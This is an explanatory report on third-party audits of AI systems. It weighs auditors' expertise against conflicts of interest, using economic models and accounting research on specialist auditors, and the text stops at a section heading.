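# Expertise and independence in third-party audits of AI systems

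## What an AI audit is, and why skill and independence can pull apart

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside body checks the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Customers, insurers and governments want such audits because they cannot inspect the technology themselves and have some reason to doubt what a developer tells them about its own product. Demand grew quickly in 2026, when six large AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

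The firms best able to do this work often sell other services to the same companies. Suppose a developer pays a specialist firm to design its safety controls, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring that catches misuse, and rules on who may approve a release. A year later, the developer needs an independent audit of those controls and hires the same firm, which knows them better than any other firm does. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a similar case and argues that outsiders should question such a firm's objectivity. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial stake in strict entry rules. The White House accord that led to the current round of hiring doesn't settle the case, because it defines neither a qualified assessor nor independence.

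The developer's choice isn't obviously bad. The firm already knows where the controls are weak, which a new auditor might need weeks to learn. But the firm would be assessing its own work, and a damning report would hurt its advisory business.

### Audits, evaluations, certificates and advice

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of work. An evaluation is a technical test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as running a model through a set of hacking tasks and scoring the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from verification, which is confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit can include both. It also draws on other evidence, such as staff interviews, incident reports and decision logs, and assesses all of it against a criterion,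 such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own published safety policy.

According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an effective external audit must also produce a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on, and the auditor must have formal access to the system. But there are few agreed criteria for passing or failing an AI system. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, the staff accept that without consensus standards an audit may become a matter of weighing many factors, so they want auditors to disclose their scope and methods.

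A certification body issues a certificate stating that a system or organisation meets a published standard, usually after an audit and for a limited period. Accreditation is when an authority formally recognises that the auditing or certifying body is itself competent and impartial.

Consulting differs from all of these because a consultant works for the client and has no duty to outsiders. The client may also pay an auditor, but the auditor's report is for people who have to rely on it without seeing the evidence. The company being audited is the auditee, and anything else the audit firm sells to it is a non-audit service.

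Writers on AI audits agree that a company checking its own product is doing a first-party audit, but they define "second-party" and "third-party" differently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party audit as one done by the other side of a contract, such as a public agency testing a facial recognition tool it is buying, and a third-party audit as one done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for that purpose. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts any contractor to the developer as second-party, including the Big Four accounting firms, and only bodies with no contract as third parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same division under other names, calling auditors hired by the company "external" and regulators, journalists and non-profits that it has not hired "third-party".

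Under the broad usage, a third party is any outside body, whether or not the auditee pays it, so the effect of payment remains a question to investigate. The narrow usage rightly treats payment as important, but it makes the conflict of interest hard to discuss, because an auditor paid by the developer is by definition not a third party.

### Finding a problem and reporting it

The most common definition of audit quality comes from accounting, where *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined it as the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". In an AI audit, the breach might be a safety filter that fails under a simple attack, a dangerous capability that the developer missed, or a false statement in a safety report. Finding the problem depends on the auditor's competence, meaning skill, access and effort,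 while reporting it depends on the auditor's independence.

A problem comes to light only if the auditor both finds it and reports it, so strength in one step can't make up for complete failure in the other. Suppose an expert firm with consulting ties finds 80% of the serious problems and reports 60% of those, so 48% come to light. A firm with no ties finds 40% and reports nearly all of them, so just under 40% come to light. On these numbers the conflicted expert is the better auditor, but it becomes the worse one if its reporting rate drops below about half. Who should audit AI therefore depends largely on how much expertise improves detection and how much conflicts of interest reduce reporting, and general principles about conflicts of interest won't settle that.

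Many outside researchers are independent but can't audit competently. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered political advertisements, saying they had broken its terms of service. Farley and Lansang (2025) cite the episode in *AI Auditing* when they argue that researchers who work without the company's cooperation are hardly auditors, because they can report whatever they like but often can't see the data or the model. Some companies would also rather not have a competent auditor. Farley and Lansang quote Cathy O'Neil, who founded an algorithm-auditing consultancy, on what company lawyers say: once an audit finds a problem the company can't fix, the company can no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. According to O'Neil, this is the most common reason for losing an auditing job.

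The two steps affect each other. An auditor who lacks independence and fears an unwelcome finding can agree to a narrow scope or stop testing early, which lowers the chance of finding the problem. Weak skills can also make it harder to stand by a finding. Desai describes an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in a model and then faces a developer that disputes it. An evaluator with weak technical skills would struggle to defend that finding.

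*Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) presents DeAngelo's definition alongside a later one by DeFond and Zhang, under which a better audit gives greater assurance that the company's reporting is of high quality. The paper also cites a survey in which audit professionals equated quality with compliance with auditing standards. Compliance is of little use as a measure for frontier AI, where accepted standards are only starting to appear. DeAngelo's find-and-report definition also falls short because it ignores false alarms, so an auditor who reports dangers that don't exist is rated no lower for doing so.

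Both steps fail in practice. Rajgopal and colleagues examined 141 enforcement cases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 153 investor lawsuits over allegedly bad audits. The most common allegation, made in 200 cases, was that the auditor had failed to gather enough competent evidence. Lack of independence from the client was alleged in 122. Most cases settled, so these are allegations rather than proven faults, and a sample of notorious audits can't show how often ordinary ones go wrong.

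### What threatens independence

Accounting has the fullest set of rules on independence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2024), distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, is the auditor's actual freedom from influences that compromise judgement. Independence in appearance depends on whether a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude, after weighing the relevant facts, that the auditor is independent. The third party needn't be an accountant but must understand the subject, which is hard when the subject is advanced AI.

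Appearing independent matters because a report that nobody believes is of little use, even if it's right. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some AI evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. These attacks concern the evaluators' beliefs rather than consulting fees. A public body's independence can also be questioned when no AI company is paying it. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to the White House.

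IESBA sorts the threats into five kinds. The definitions below follow its code, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

- **Self-interest:** a financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement. The lead auditor owns shares in the developer.
- **Self-review:** the auditor has to judge work that the auditor or a colleague did earlier. A firm audits the misuse monitor that its own engineers built.
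- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. An evaluator has tested every model from one laboratory for years and counts half its safety team as friends.
- **Advocacy:** the auditor promotes the client's position. A firm lobbies a regulator to treat a model as low-risk, then audits the risk assessment.
- **Intimidation:** real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. A developer hints that a harsh report will mean no access to its next model.

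An auditor can have a financial interest in a client without owning its shares or selling it consulting. Fee dependence is the share of an auditor's income that comes from a single client, and a firm that depends on one client for its income can't easily afford to lose it. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the warning threshold. They doubt that auditors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, could stay below it, since there are so few such companies.

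Non-audit services can raise any of the five threats. IESBA regulates ten types of these services, and most have a fairly natural AI counterpart. The AI counterparts and main threats in the table are extrapolations.

| Service in the accountants' code | What an AI audit firm might sell | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology systems | Building or installing safety filters, monitoring software or testing tools | Self-review |
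| Internal audit | Running the developer's red team, which attacks the system to find weaknesses | Self-review |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | Drafting compliance files and system cards (published descriptions of a model's properties and risks) | Self-review |
| Valuation | Estimating the size of a risk for a board or an insurer | Self-review |
| Legal services and litigation support | Arguing the developer's case before a regulator or court | Advocacy |
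| Recruiting | Finding the developer's head of safety | Familiarity |
| Corporate finance | Promoting the technology to investors in a funding round | Advocacy |

Administrative and tax services are the remaining items of the ten, and they raise no special problem for AI. Self-interest is a concern for every item in the table because each brings in money that the firm would like to keep.

IESBA bars an audit firm from taking on management's responsibilities, including responsibility for designing, implementing, monitoring or maintaining internal control. The firm may make recommendations if the client's managers make the decisions and someone suitably skilled oversees the work, though IESBA warns about the risk of self-review. The firm in the opening case appears to have broken this rule if it took charge of designing the controls. The case is less clear if the firm proposed them and the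 developer's own staff chose. A frontier developer has people who can make such a choice, but a regional insurer that buys in an AI pricing tool may not, and would probably adopt whatever the firm recommends.

This line is easy to cross without noticing. Farley and Lansang, who favour strict government oversight of auditors, illustrate a good audit with an imagined insurer whose pricing system treats some neighbourhoods unfairly. The auditor finds the cause, plans a fix, introduces controls into the company's systems, and monitors compliance in later audits, so from the second year on it is reviewing its own controls.

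### Why the skill and the conflict sit in the same firms

Few people can judge an advanced AI system. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in outside safety evaluation of frontier AI had only a few hundred employees doing that work full-time. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the skills also go out of date, because the systems change faster than the methods for testing them. Much of what an auditor needs to know about training and safeguarding a large model is confidential, so the people who know it have mostly learned it by building such models or advising those who do.

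Many experts on frontier AI own equity in frontier developers, and those who have left a privately held company may find it hard to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding everyone with such holdings would leave too few auditors. They propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the auditee and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Where a long waiting period between jobs would be too restrictive, they would let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. These exceptions would look odd in a field with plenty of auditors.

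Money has the same effect, since consulting often pays better than auditing. A client can see what it got from a consultant, such as a working monitor or a finished compliance file. A clean audit report looks much the same whether the auditor spent three months on it or three days, so cheaper competitors can undercut careful auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a working technology auditor, makes this complaint and asks for rules on auditors partly for that reason. If audits earn little profit, a firm has an obvious motive to pay its experts with income from advisory work.

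Advisory work may also improve a firm's audits. Information gained in consulting can make an audit better or cheaper, and information gained in an audit can do the same for consulting. This effect, called knowledge spillover, is the main argument for letting one firm do both. A similar argument favours specialist auditors, who have concentrated experience of one industry or technology but are likely to depend on a small circle of clients.

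Universities employ many people who have the technical skills and no consulting business to protect, and Brundage and colleagues want to train them for audit work. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test governance and evidence, so neither group can assess everything. A team from several organisations could combine these skills, though someone would have to manage each member's conflicts of interest.

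### Why the evidence comes from accounting

There is no long record of AI audits to show whether consulting ties do more harm than expertise does good, but there is one for financial audits. Accounting firms have sold both audits and advice to the same clients for decades, and listed companies in the United States disclose what they pay their auditors for audits and for other services. Failures tend to surface eventually, when a company restates its accounts, a regulator brings a case or investors sue. The allegations that Rajgopal and colleagues collected concern violations from 1978 to 2016. Governments have also changed the rules several times, notably in the United States with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, so researchers can compare audits before and after. AI developers have no equivalent of a restatement, in which a company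 formally admits that an earlier report was wrong, and a missed flaw in a model may stay hidden until it does damage.

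## The economics of an auditor who also sells advice

Economic theory doesn't settle whether consulting does audits more harm than good, but it makes clear what the answer depends on. Most models start from DeAngelo's find-and-report definition of audit quality. Let d be the probability that an auditor finds a material problem when there is one, and r the probability that it reports the problem once found. Audit quality q is then:

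q = d × r

Economists treat r as the result of an auditor's choice between speaking up and keeping quiet, and most of their work on independence studies what affects that choice.

### When reporting pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and the client wants it left out of the report. Let A be the auditor's expected future profit from auditing this client, C the expected future profit from advising it, and s the chance that the client leaves if the auditor reports the problem. Reporting the problem is then worth (1 − s) × (A + C) to the auditor.

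Silence keeps the client but carries a risk. With probability e, outsiders eventually discover the problem. The auditor then pays L in fines and damages, and loses R in profit from other clients who no longer trust it. Silence is therefore worth (A + C) − e × (L + R). A purely self-interested auditor reports when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

e × (L + R) > s × (A + C)

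An auditor has a financial reason to report a problem when the expected cost of silence is greater than the expected profit lost by reporting. Consulting for the same client increases the profit at risk. Suppose exposure would cost the auditor 20 million dollars and has a 10% chance of happening, so silence costs 2 million on average. The client is worth 1 million in future audit profit and has a 50% chance of leaving over a bad report. Reporting then costs 500,000 dollars on average, and the auditor reports. If the auditor also expects 5 million in consulting profit from the client, reporting costs 3 million on average, and the auditor keeps quiet. The chance of exposure would now have to exceed 15% for the auditor to report, up from 2.5% without the consulting.

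Not every problem meets the condition, because some would come to light within weeks and others might stay hidden for years. The share of found problems that meet it is r, and consulting lowers r by making the condition harder to meet.

C is the profit, not the revenue, that the auditor would lose with the client's consulting contract. If its consultants could earn just as much working for someone else, C would be zero. The model leaves out auditors' scruples. Because it covers only deliberate choices, it also leaves out unconscious bias, which Brundage and colleagues warn can result from payment by the client.

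### Profits tied to one client

An auditor that sells no advice can still have a financial stake in keeping a client. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained how a competitive audit market can still produce profits tied to a particular client. In a made-up example, a new auditor spends $1.3 million on the first year's audit, because it has to learn how the client works, and $1 million a year after that. Any rival would have to learn the same things, and the client would have to explain itself again, so the incumbent can charge $1.1 million a year without losing the job. Over the next four years it earns $400,000 above its costs. Firms competing for the client expect this, so they bid the first-year fee down to $900,000, which is $400,000 below cost, a practice accountants call low-balling.

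The auditor only breaks even over the five years (ignoring interest). But after the first year, it stands to lose $400,000 if the client dismisses it, which gives the client some power over the report.

When an auditor charges a low first-year fee, the threat to its independence comes from the profit it still expects to earn from the client. Regulators have often worried instead that the auditor will go easy on the client until it has made its money back. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, point out that a rational firm wouldn't behave this way, because the first-year loss stays the same whatever the auditor does next.

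Barua and colleagues found that the discount many earlier studies reported in first-year audit fees was probably a measurement error. Companies often change auditors partway through a year and have to disclose only the new auditor's fee, which covers only part of the year's work. When they corrected for this in 46,970 company-years of American data from 2004 to 2015, first-year fees were higher than normal on average.

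This weakens DeAngelo's account of how firms bid for clients, but it doesn't show that auditors earn no client-specific profits. Where competition is weak, an auditor can earn those profits later without discounting its initial fee. Barua and colleagues cite a 1999 model by Chan in which specialised audit firms have enough market power to avoid discounting. The few firms able to audit an advanced AI model are probably closer to Chan's case than to DeAngelo's.

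### Other clients as a guarantee

DeAngelo's second result is that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. An auditor caught hiding a problem may lose its other clients, so its profits from them work like a deposit it forfeits if caught. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, call this a "collateral bond".

In the simplest version, an auditor has n equally profitable clients and faces no legal liability. Reporting a client's problem always loses that client, and being exposed for not reporting it always loses all the others. The auditor therefore reports when the chance of exposure, e, is greater than 1/(n − 1). A firm with 100 clients reports if that chance is just over 1%, while a firm with five clients reports only if it is more than 25%.

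Suppose each firm sells consulting to one of its clients and earns four times as much profit from it as from that client's audit. The large firm needs a chance of exposure of about 5% to report on that client. The small firm would need 125%, which is impossible, so it never reports. But if each firm sold the same amount of consulting to every client, and all of them left after a scandal, the thresholds would return to 1% and 25%, because the deposit would have grown as much as the temptation. On this reasoning, consulting is dangerous when it is concentrated in a few clients. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, accordingly treats the spread of fee income across clients as the key private safeguard. However, consulting customers may not leave after an audit scandal, since they can judge the advice for themselves. Consulting profit would then increase the temptation but add very little to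 the deposit.

An auditor's dependence on a client may also be better measured at the local office than across the whole firm. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that the largest client of each of the then Big Five accounting firms made up less than 0.2% of the firm's business, measured by clients' sales. But local offices sign the contracts and issue the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of a local office's business. Losing a big one could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the partners. Big clients also bring bigger lawsuits and worse publicity, so both sides of the reporting condition grow with the client. In their data, the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity seemed to outweigh the risk of losing the client. Among financially troubled companies, those that made up more of the local office's business were more likely to get a public warning about their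 survival.

Simunic and Stein doubted DeAngelo's argument that larger audit firms are more independent. They noted that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client, and they thought it extreme to assume that a dishonest auditor loses every other client. They also argued that the threat of prison and the loss of a licence probably outweighs any worry about fees, so deliberate lying should be about equally rare in large and small firms. In their view, auditors differ mainly in how likely they are to find problems. They made an exception for audits with vague criteria, where an auditor can be lenient without clearly lying. Most AI audits fall under this exception because there are so few agreed criteria, so the argument that auditors will report what they find applies poorly to them.

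### When auditing and consulting share knowledge

Simunic (1984), in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence*, analysed the two services as joint products. Knowledge gained from providing either service can help a firm provide the other. A firm that built a developer's misuse monitor can test it more cheaply, and auditing the monitor teaches a firm what to offer when the developer wants a better one.

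An outside consultant or a new auditor lacks this knowledge and can't match the incumbent's price, so the incumbent can keep part of the saving as profit. That profit depends on staying on good terms with the client. The shared knowledge that makes it efficient to buy both services from one firm therefore also raises the right side of the reporting condition, so joint supply can raise d while lowering r.

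Shared knowledge need not raise d, though. A firm that saves three weeks of preparation can spend them on extra tests, or run the same tests as before and keep the savings. In the second case, d stays the same and only the temptation grows. Simunic's evidence for shared knowledge was that clients who bought consulting from their auditor also paid higher audit fees, which makes sense if cheaper auditing leads clients to buy a lot more of it. But a complicated company may buy a lot of both services anyway, so the higher fees are weak evidence of shared knowledge and even weaker evidence of better audits.

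Chan and Liu, in *The Effects of Restricting Nonaudit Services on Audit Quality and Audit Value*, built a model in which the auditor chooses both how thoroughly to investigate and what to report. With a more thorough investigation, the auditor is more likely to recognise an unsound client and also learns more about the client's business, which makes later consulting more valuable. But the auditor gets the consulting work only if it gives the client a clean report and the client's project succeeds. It pays damages only if it gives a clean report to an unsound client whose project fails. If an unsound client's project has an 80% chance of succeeding, the auditor conceals what it found whenever the consulting profit is more than a quarter of the damages.

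Chan and Liu then let a regulator cap the consulting. A tight enough cap makes the auditor fully honest, because no remaining contract is worth the risk of hiding bad news. But the auditor also puts in less effort, since it has less to gain from knowing the client well. The net effect on audit quality depends on legal liability. Quality rises if liability is high, because a fairly mild cap is enough to secure honesty, but falls if liability is low, because the regulator has to remove most of the consulting. With no liability and no consulting, the auditor has no reason to look for problems. A cap that is slightly too loose is worse than no cap, because the auditor puts in less effort and still hides bad news when the contract is large enough.

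This is a real argument against banning consulting while auditors face little liability, but it depends on two features of the model. Chan and Liu leave out reputation, which could keep an auditor working hard without the threat of damages. They also assume that knowledge flows only from auditing to consulting. In AI, the hope is mainly that experience building systems will help auditors test them, so a ban would deprive auditors of knowledge rather than motivation. Auditors might still get that knowledge by consulting for companies they don't audit.

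### A worked example

The figures below for d and r are illustrative and don't come from any study. The last column shows how often a system with a clean report has a serious problem, calculated with a formula from Chan and Liu. The calculation assumes that 30% of audited systems have a serious problem and that auditors never raise false alarms.

| Auditor | d | r | q | Clean reports that are wrong |
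|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist that also consults for the auditee | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 20% |
| Independent generalist | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 22% |
| Audit-only specialist | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 16% |

The consulting specialist does a better audit than the generalist unless the specialist's r drops below 0.475, which is the generalist's quality of 0.3325 divided by 0.70. So if these two were the only auditors available, a strict independence rule would make audits worse.

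The audit-only specialist beats both. The consulting specialist finds a sixth more problems than the audit-only specialist, but this makes up for a lower r only if r falls by less than a seventh, which means staying above about 0.77. In the example, r falls by a third.

The choice of auditor therefore depends largely on whether audit-only specialists exist and can stay good at auditing without advisory work or the income from it. If the audit-only specialist's d fell from 0.60 to below 0.47, the consulting specialist would become the better choice.

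The example also treats d and r as unrelated, although a conflicted auditor may search less hard. It treats all problems alike as well, but the client will press hardest over the most damaging findings, so an auditor that reports 60% of problems might be reporting mostly the minor ones.

As the last column shows, a clean report from even the best of the three auditors only lowers the chance of a serious problem from 30% to 16%, so a customer who takes it as proof of safety would be badly misled.

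### What theory leaves open

The models differ on whether the net effect is positive or negative because they make different assumptions about how consulting affects the auditor's incentives. In Chan and Liu's model, an auditor that reports bad news loses the consulting contract. They contrast this with a 2022 model by Mahieux, in which an auditor that detects fraud can use it to bargain with the manager for consulting work. The prospect of that work makes the auditor search harder, but a finding the auditor can trade for a contract does the public little good unless it also appears in the report.

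Competition between firms can change audit quality even if consulting has no effect on an auditor's honesty or knowledge. Friedman and Mahieux's *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?* models this effect. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Separating Auditing from Consulting*, the model has three client companies with high, medium and low risk, a better and a worse auditor, and one firm that only consults. When a regulator bans auditors from advising their own audit clients, consulting prices rise because each client has fewer sellers to choose from. The better auditor may then drop the medium-risk company as an audit client and sell it advice instead, which leaves that company with the worse auditor. With other costs and risks, the ban can raise average audit quality. These shifts could matter a lot in AI auditing, where a client dropped by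 a good auditor has few other capable firms to choose from.

Whether reputation keeps auditors honest depends on how often failures come to light. In the model in *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003), outsiders learn the truth about an unsound client only if it fails, and an auditor caught lying has to leave the industry. The smallest bribe a reputable auditor would accept is the chance of being caught multiplied by the value of its future fees. If those fees are worth 9 million dollars today and unsound clients fail 40% of the time, that bribe is 3.6 million dollars. If they fail only 5% of the time, it drops to 450,000. McLennan and Park note that such a bribe can be hard to recognise because it may take the form of a consulting contract. A dangerous flaw in an AI model may go years without causing visible harm, in which case, by this logic, a small bribe would be enough to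 keep the auditor silent.

In McLennan and Park's model, reputable auditors refuse bribes because they can charge more than others and don't want to lose that premium. The premium eventually shrinks as more auditors become reputable, and beyond a certain number they all start to take bribes. Stricter independence rules raise that number but don't remove it. Ho's (2019) dissertation on competition in the market for accounting services reaches the compatible result that audit quality is highest at an intermediate level of competition, because a monopolist has little reason to try hard and very intense competition pushes auditors towards other sources of income. A government that wants many new AI auditors quickly would have to worry about this, although McLennan and Park's result partly reflects their assumption that an auditor can't earn a good reputation by behaving well.

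DeAngelo and Simunic describe clients putting pressure on an auditor they already have, but a client can also choose an auditor that is already lenient. McLennan and Park find that companies with good prospects pay extra for a reputable auditor, while weaker ones hire an auditor that will lie if necessary. Lenders know which auditors are which and charge the weaker companies higher interest. *The provision of nonaudit services by accounting firms to their audit clients* makes the related argument that companies whose investors have most reason to distrust the managers buy relatively less consulting advice from their auditor, so as not to undermine the audit.

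Both arguments hold only if the people relying on an audit can tell good auditors from bad ones and will penalize a developer for choosing badly. Some AI developers have customers or insurers who can do this. But if a developer needs a certificate only to satisfy a legal requirement or complete a purchasing form, it loses nothing by choosing a lenient auditor, and the most lenient one will tend to win the business. Brundage and colleagues suggest having audits paid for by insurers or regulators, who would benefit from accurate results, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence on how these arrangements work.

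An auditee can also exploit an auditor without replacing it. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) models an auditor and a manager negotiating over the value of an asset. The auditor privately settles on a value between 1 and 9, and because rejecting the manager's figure is costly, it accepts anything within 1 of its own. If it tells the manager that the right answer is 5, the manager reports 6. The auditor tolerates a larger gap when rejection is more costly. If the cost went up fourfold in this example, perhaps because a consulting contract was at stake, the manager could report 7 and the auditor would accept it.

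Matsuno's auditor does better by giving only a range, which steers the manager without revealing exactly what will pass. A firm that advises a developer on its safety controls and later audits them would find it hard to stay vague, since clients pay consultants for specific answers. Matsuno also argues that auditors' private guidance may partly explain why over 99% of listed American companies get a clean opinion. If so, a high pass rate among AI audits could mean that the auditors were lenient, or that developers fixed the problems before the report came out.

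## Do specialist auditors do better audits? Evidence from company accounts

The case for hiring a specialist with consulting ties depends on the specialist finding more problems than an independent generalist would. Accounting researchers have long tested a version of this idea by comparing companies whose auditor specialises in their industry with companies whose auditor doesn't. They mostly use published accounts, audit reports and fees. Early studies found that specialists did better audits. Later studies, which compared more similar companies, mostly found no difference between specialist firms and other audit firms, though there is some evidence that the lead auditor's own expertise matters.

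### Measuring audit quality from the outside

Researchers can't count the problems that auditors miss, so they look for signs of them in clients' accounts. They most often look at accruals, which are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale adds to this year's profit, but the cash arrives next year. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but they depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, which managers can skew to exaggerate profits.

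Researchers use other companies in the same industry and year to estimate how large a company's accruals should be. Minutti-Meza (2010), in *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, uses a common version of the model:

accruals = α + β₁ × change in revenue + β₂ × property, plant and equipment + β₃ × return on assets + ε

The last term, ε, is the part of accruals that the model doesn't predict, which accountants call discretionary accruals. If the model predicts accruals worth 4% of a company's assets and the company reports 7%, its discretionary accruals are 3% of assets. Studies of specialists usually ignore whether the figure is positive or negative, since a good auditor should stop a client from understating profit as well as overstating it. They treat a smaller absolute value as evidence of a better audit.

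Discretionary accruals can also have innocent causes, such as an unusual business model, and they are a weak test for manipulation. Minutti-Meza cites simulations by Stubben, who added 1% of artificial manipulation to companies' revenue and expenses. The standard accruals model detected it in 11.6% of samples, and a newer model based only on revenue detected it in 23.6%. An auditor could therefore prevent a fair amount of manipulation without researchers noticing a difference.

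Restatements are better evidence of a bad audit, because the company admits that its earlier accounts were wrong. But they are rare, and an error that nobody discovers never leads to one. A restatement may also occur because a skilled new auditor found an error that the previous one missed.

Some researchers count going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns publicly that a client may not survive. This measure comes closest to showing whether an auditor will report bad news that the client would rather hide. However, it applies only to companies in financial trouble, and auditors who warn too readily score well on it.

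Two other measures reflect what clients and investors think of an audit. The first is the fee. Clients may pay more for better work, but they may also pay more because the auditor spent longer on the job or had more bargaining power. The second is how strongly a company's share price reacts when its profits surprise investors. A strong reaction suggests that investors trust the figures, though their trust may be misplaced.

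### Who counts as a specialist

Researchers can't observe expertise directly either, so most of them use market share:

market share = total assets of the auditor's clients in an industry ÷ total assets of all companies in that industry

Some researchers measure market share by sales, audit fees or the number of clients instead of assets. They then choose a cut-off for counting a firm as a specialist, such as having more than 30% of the industry, or having the largest share and a clear lead over the next firm. They treat market share as a sign of expertise because industry knowledge is expensive to develop, so firms that invest in it should win more clients and can then spread the cost over them. Many studies also calculate market shares within each city, because a firm's best experts on oil companies may all be in Houston.

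The main alternative is portfolio share, the proportion of an audit firm's own business that comes from one industry. A small firm that earns 80% of its income from banks but audits only 2% of the banking industry would count as a banking specialist by portfolio share but not by market share.

### The early findings

In *Auditor brand name reputations and industry specializations*, Craswell, Francis and Taylor (1995) studied the audit fees of 1,484 listed Australian companies. Among the Big Eight, the largest international accounting firms of the time, industry specialists charged 34% more on average than non-specialists. The clients could have hired another Big Eight firm for less, so they presumably thought the specialist was worth the higher fee.

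Later work on fees made this harder to interpret. Casterella, Francis and Lewis found a specialist premium in the United States only among the smaller half of companies, those with assets below about $123 million. In the larger half, fees fell as a company became bigger relative to the auditor's other clients in the industry. If companies paid the premium only for better audits, large companies should pay it too. Casterella and colleagues concluded that fees partly reflect bargaining power.

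Studies of company accounts seemed to give more direct evidence. Balsam, Krishnan and Yang (2003), in *Auditor industry specialization and earnings quality*, compared only clients of the six (later five) largest audit firms, so that the results wouldn't just reflect the advantages of a famous name. They defined specialists in six ways, ranging from clear market leadership to the number of clients in the industry. Specialists' clients had lower discretionary accruals, and their share prices reacted more strongly to profit surprises. According to Minutti-Meza, a separate 2003 study by G. V. Krishnan also found lower accruals among specialists' clients, using a 15% market share as the cut-off for specialists.

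In *National and office-specific measures of auditor industry expertise and effects on audit quality*, Reichelt and Wang (2010) asked whether expertise belonged to the audit firm or its local office. Discretionary accruals were lowest when the auditor was a specialist both nationally and in the client's city. Clients of these auditors were also less likely to meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts by exactly one cent per share, a result that can indicate manipulation, and more likely to receive a going-concern opinion. The evidence that firms specializing only at the city level did better than non-specialists was weaker. Reichelt and Wang took this to mean that a firm's national network and its local staff's knowledge both contribute to a good audit.

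*Legal Systems and Earnings Quality* (Tan and Lim, 2005) found lower discretionary accruals among specialists' clients in 28 countries between 1993 and 2003. The difference was larger in countries with weaker legal systems. By 2010, several studies using different measures and samples had associated specialist auditors with higher-quality accounts. But the estimated effects were small, between 0.3% and 2% in the main American studies, according to Minutti-Meza.

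### Comparing similar clients

Audit firms with a large market share tend to have large clients, partly because a few big clients are enough to give a firm a large share. Large companies also tend to be more stable and profitable and to have lower discretionary accruals, whoever audits them. The early studies adjusted for size but assumed that accruals change linearly with it. They don't, so the studies could have attributed part of the effect of size to the auditor.

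Minutti-Meza first reproduced the usual result with 75,188 company-years of American data from 1988 to 2008. On average, clients of national specialists were more than twice as large as other companies. After the standard adjustments, specialists' clients had lower discretionary accruals, by 0.26% to 0.37% of assets, depending on whether the auditor led the national or the city market.

Minutti-Meza then paired each specialist's client with a non-specialist's client in the same industry. The two companies had to end their financial year in the same month and differ in total assets by no more than 50%. If several companies qualified, Minutti-Meza chose the one whose share price had moved most closely with the client's over the previous four years, on the theory that investors can tell which businesses are alike. This produced 5,479 pairs for national specialists and 4,979 for city specialists.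 In both groups, the differences in discretionary accruals, revenue manipulation and going-concern opinions were no longer statistically significant.

National specialists issued going-concern warnings to 4.3% of their clients, and other auditors issued them to 10.2%. The specialists' clients were healthier, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that specialists were more lenient.

To see how much client size could explain, Minutti-Meza randomly assigned the companies to five imaginary auditors, called the one with the largest share of each industry a specialist, and repeated this 1,000 times. The imaginary specialists had no expertise, but their clients had lower discretionary accruals in 97.4% of the runs, by an average of 0.25% of assets, which is about as large as the smaller of the two effects in the real data. This happened because the auditor that drew the biggest companies became the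 specialist, and bigger companies tended to have lower accruals. The simulation probably overstates the effect of size somewhat, because many of those big companies really did have specialist auditors, who may have helped lower their accruals.

Another test used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which forced its clients to find new auditors in 2002. If specialists do better audits, accounts should have improved when a client moved from a non-specialist to a specialist. Minutti-Meza followed 393 former Andersen clients and found no such improvement, either when looking at them alone or when comparing 287 of them with similar companies that hadn't changed auditor. This is weaker evidence than the matching, because some of the new auditors hired Andersen's staff, who carried on auditing the same clients, and auditors in general may have become more cautious that year.

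The published version, Minutti-Meza (2013), adds comparisons of the same client over time and an alternative measure of industry knowledge, and reaches the same conclusion. It also finds no consistent evidence that specialists charge more.

### Objections to matching

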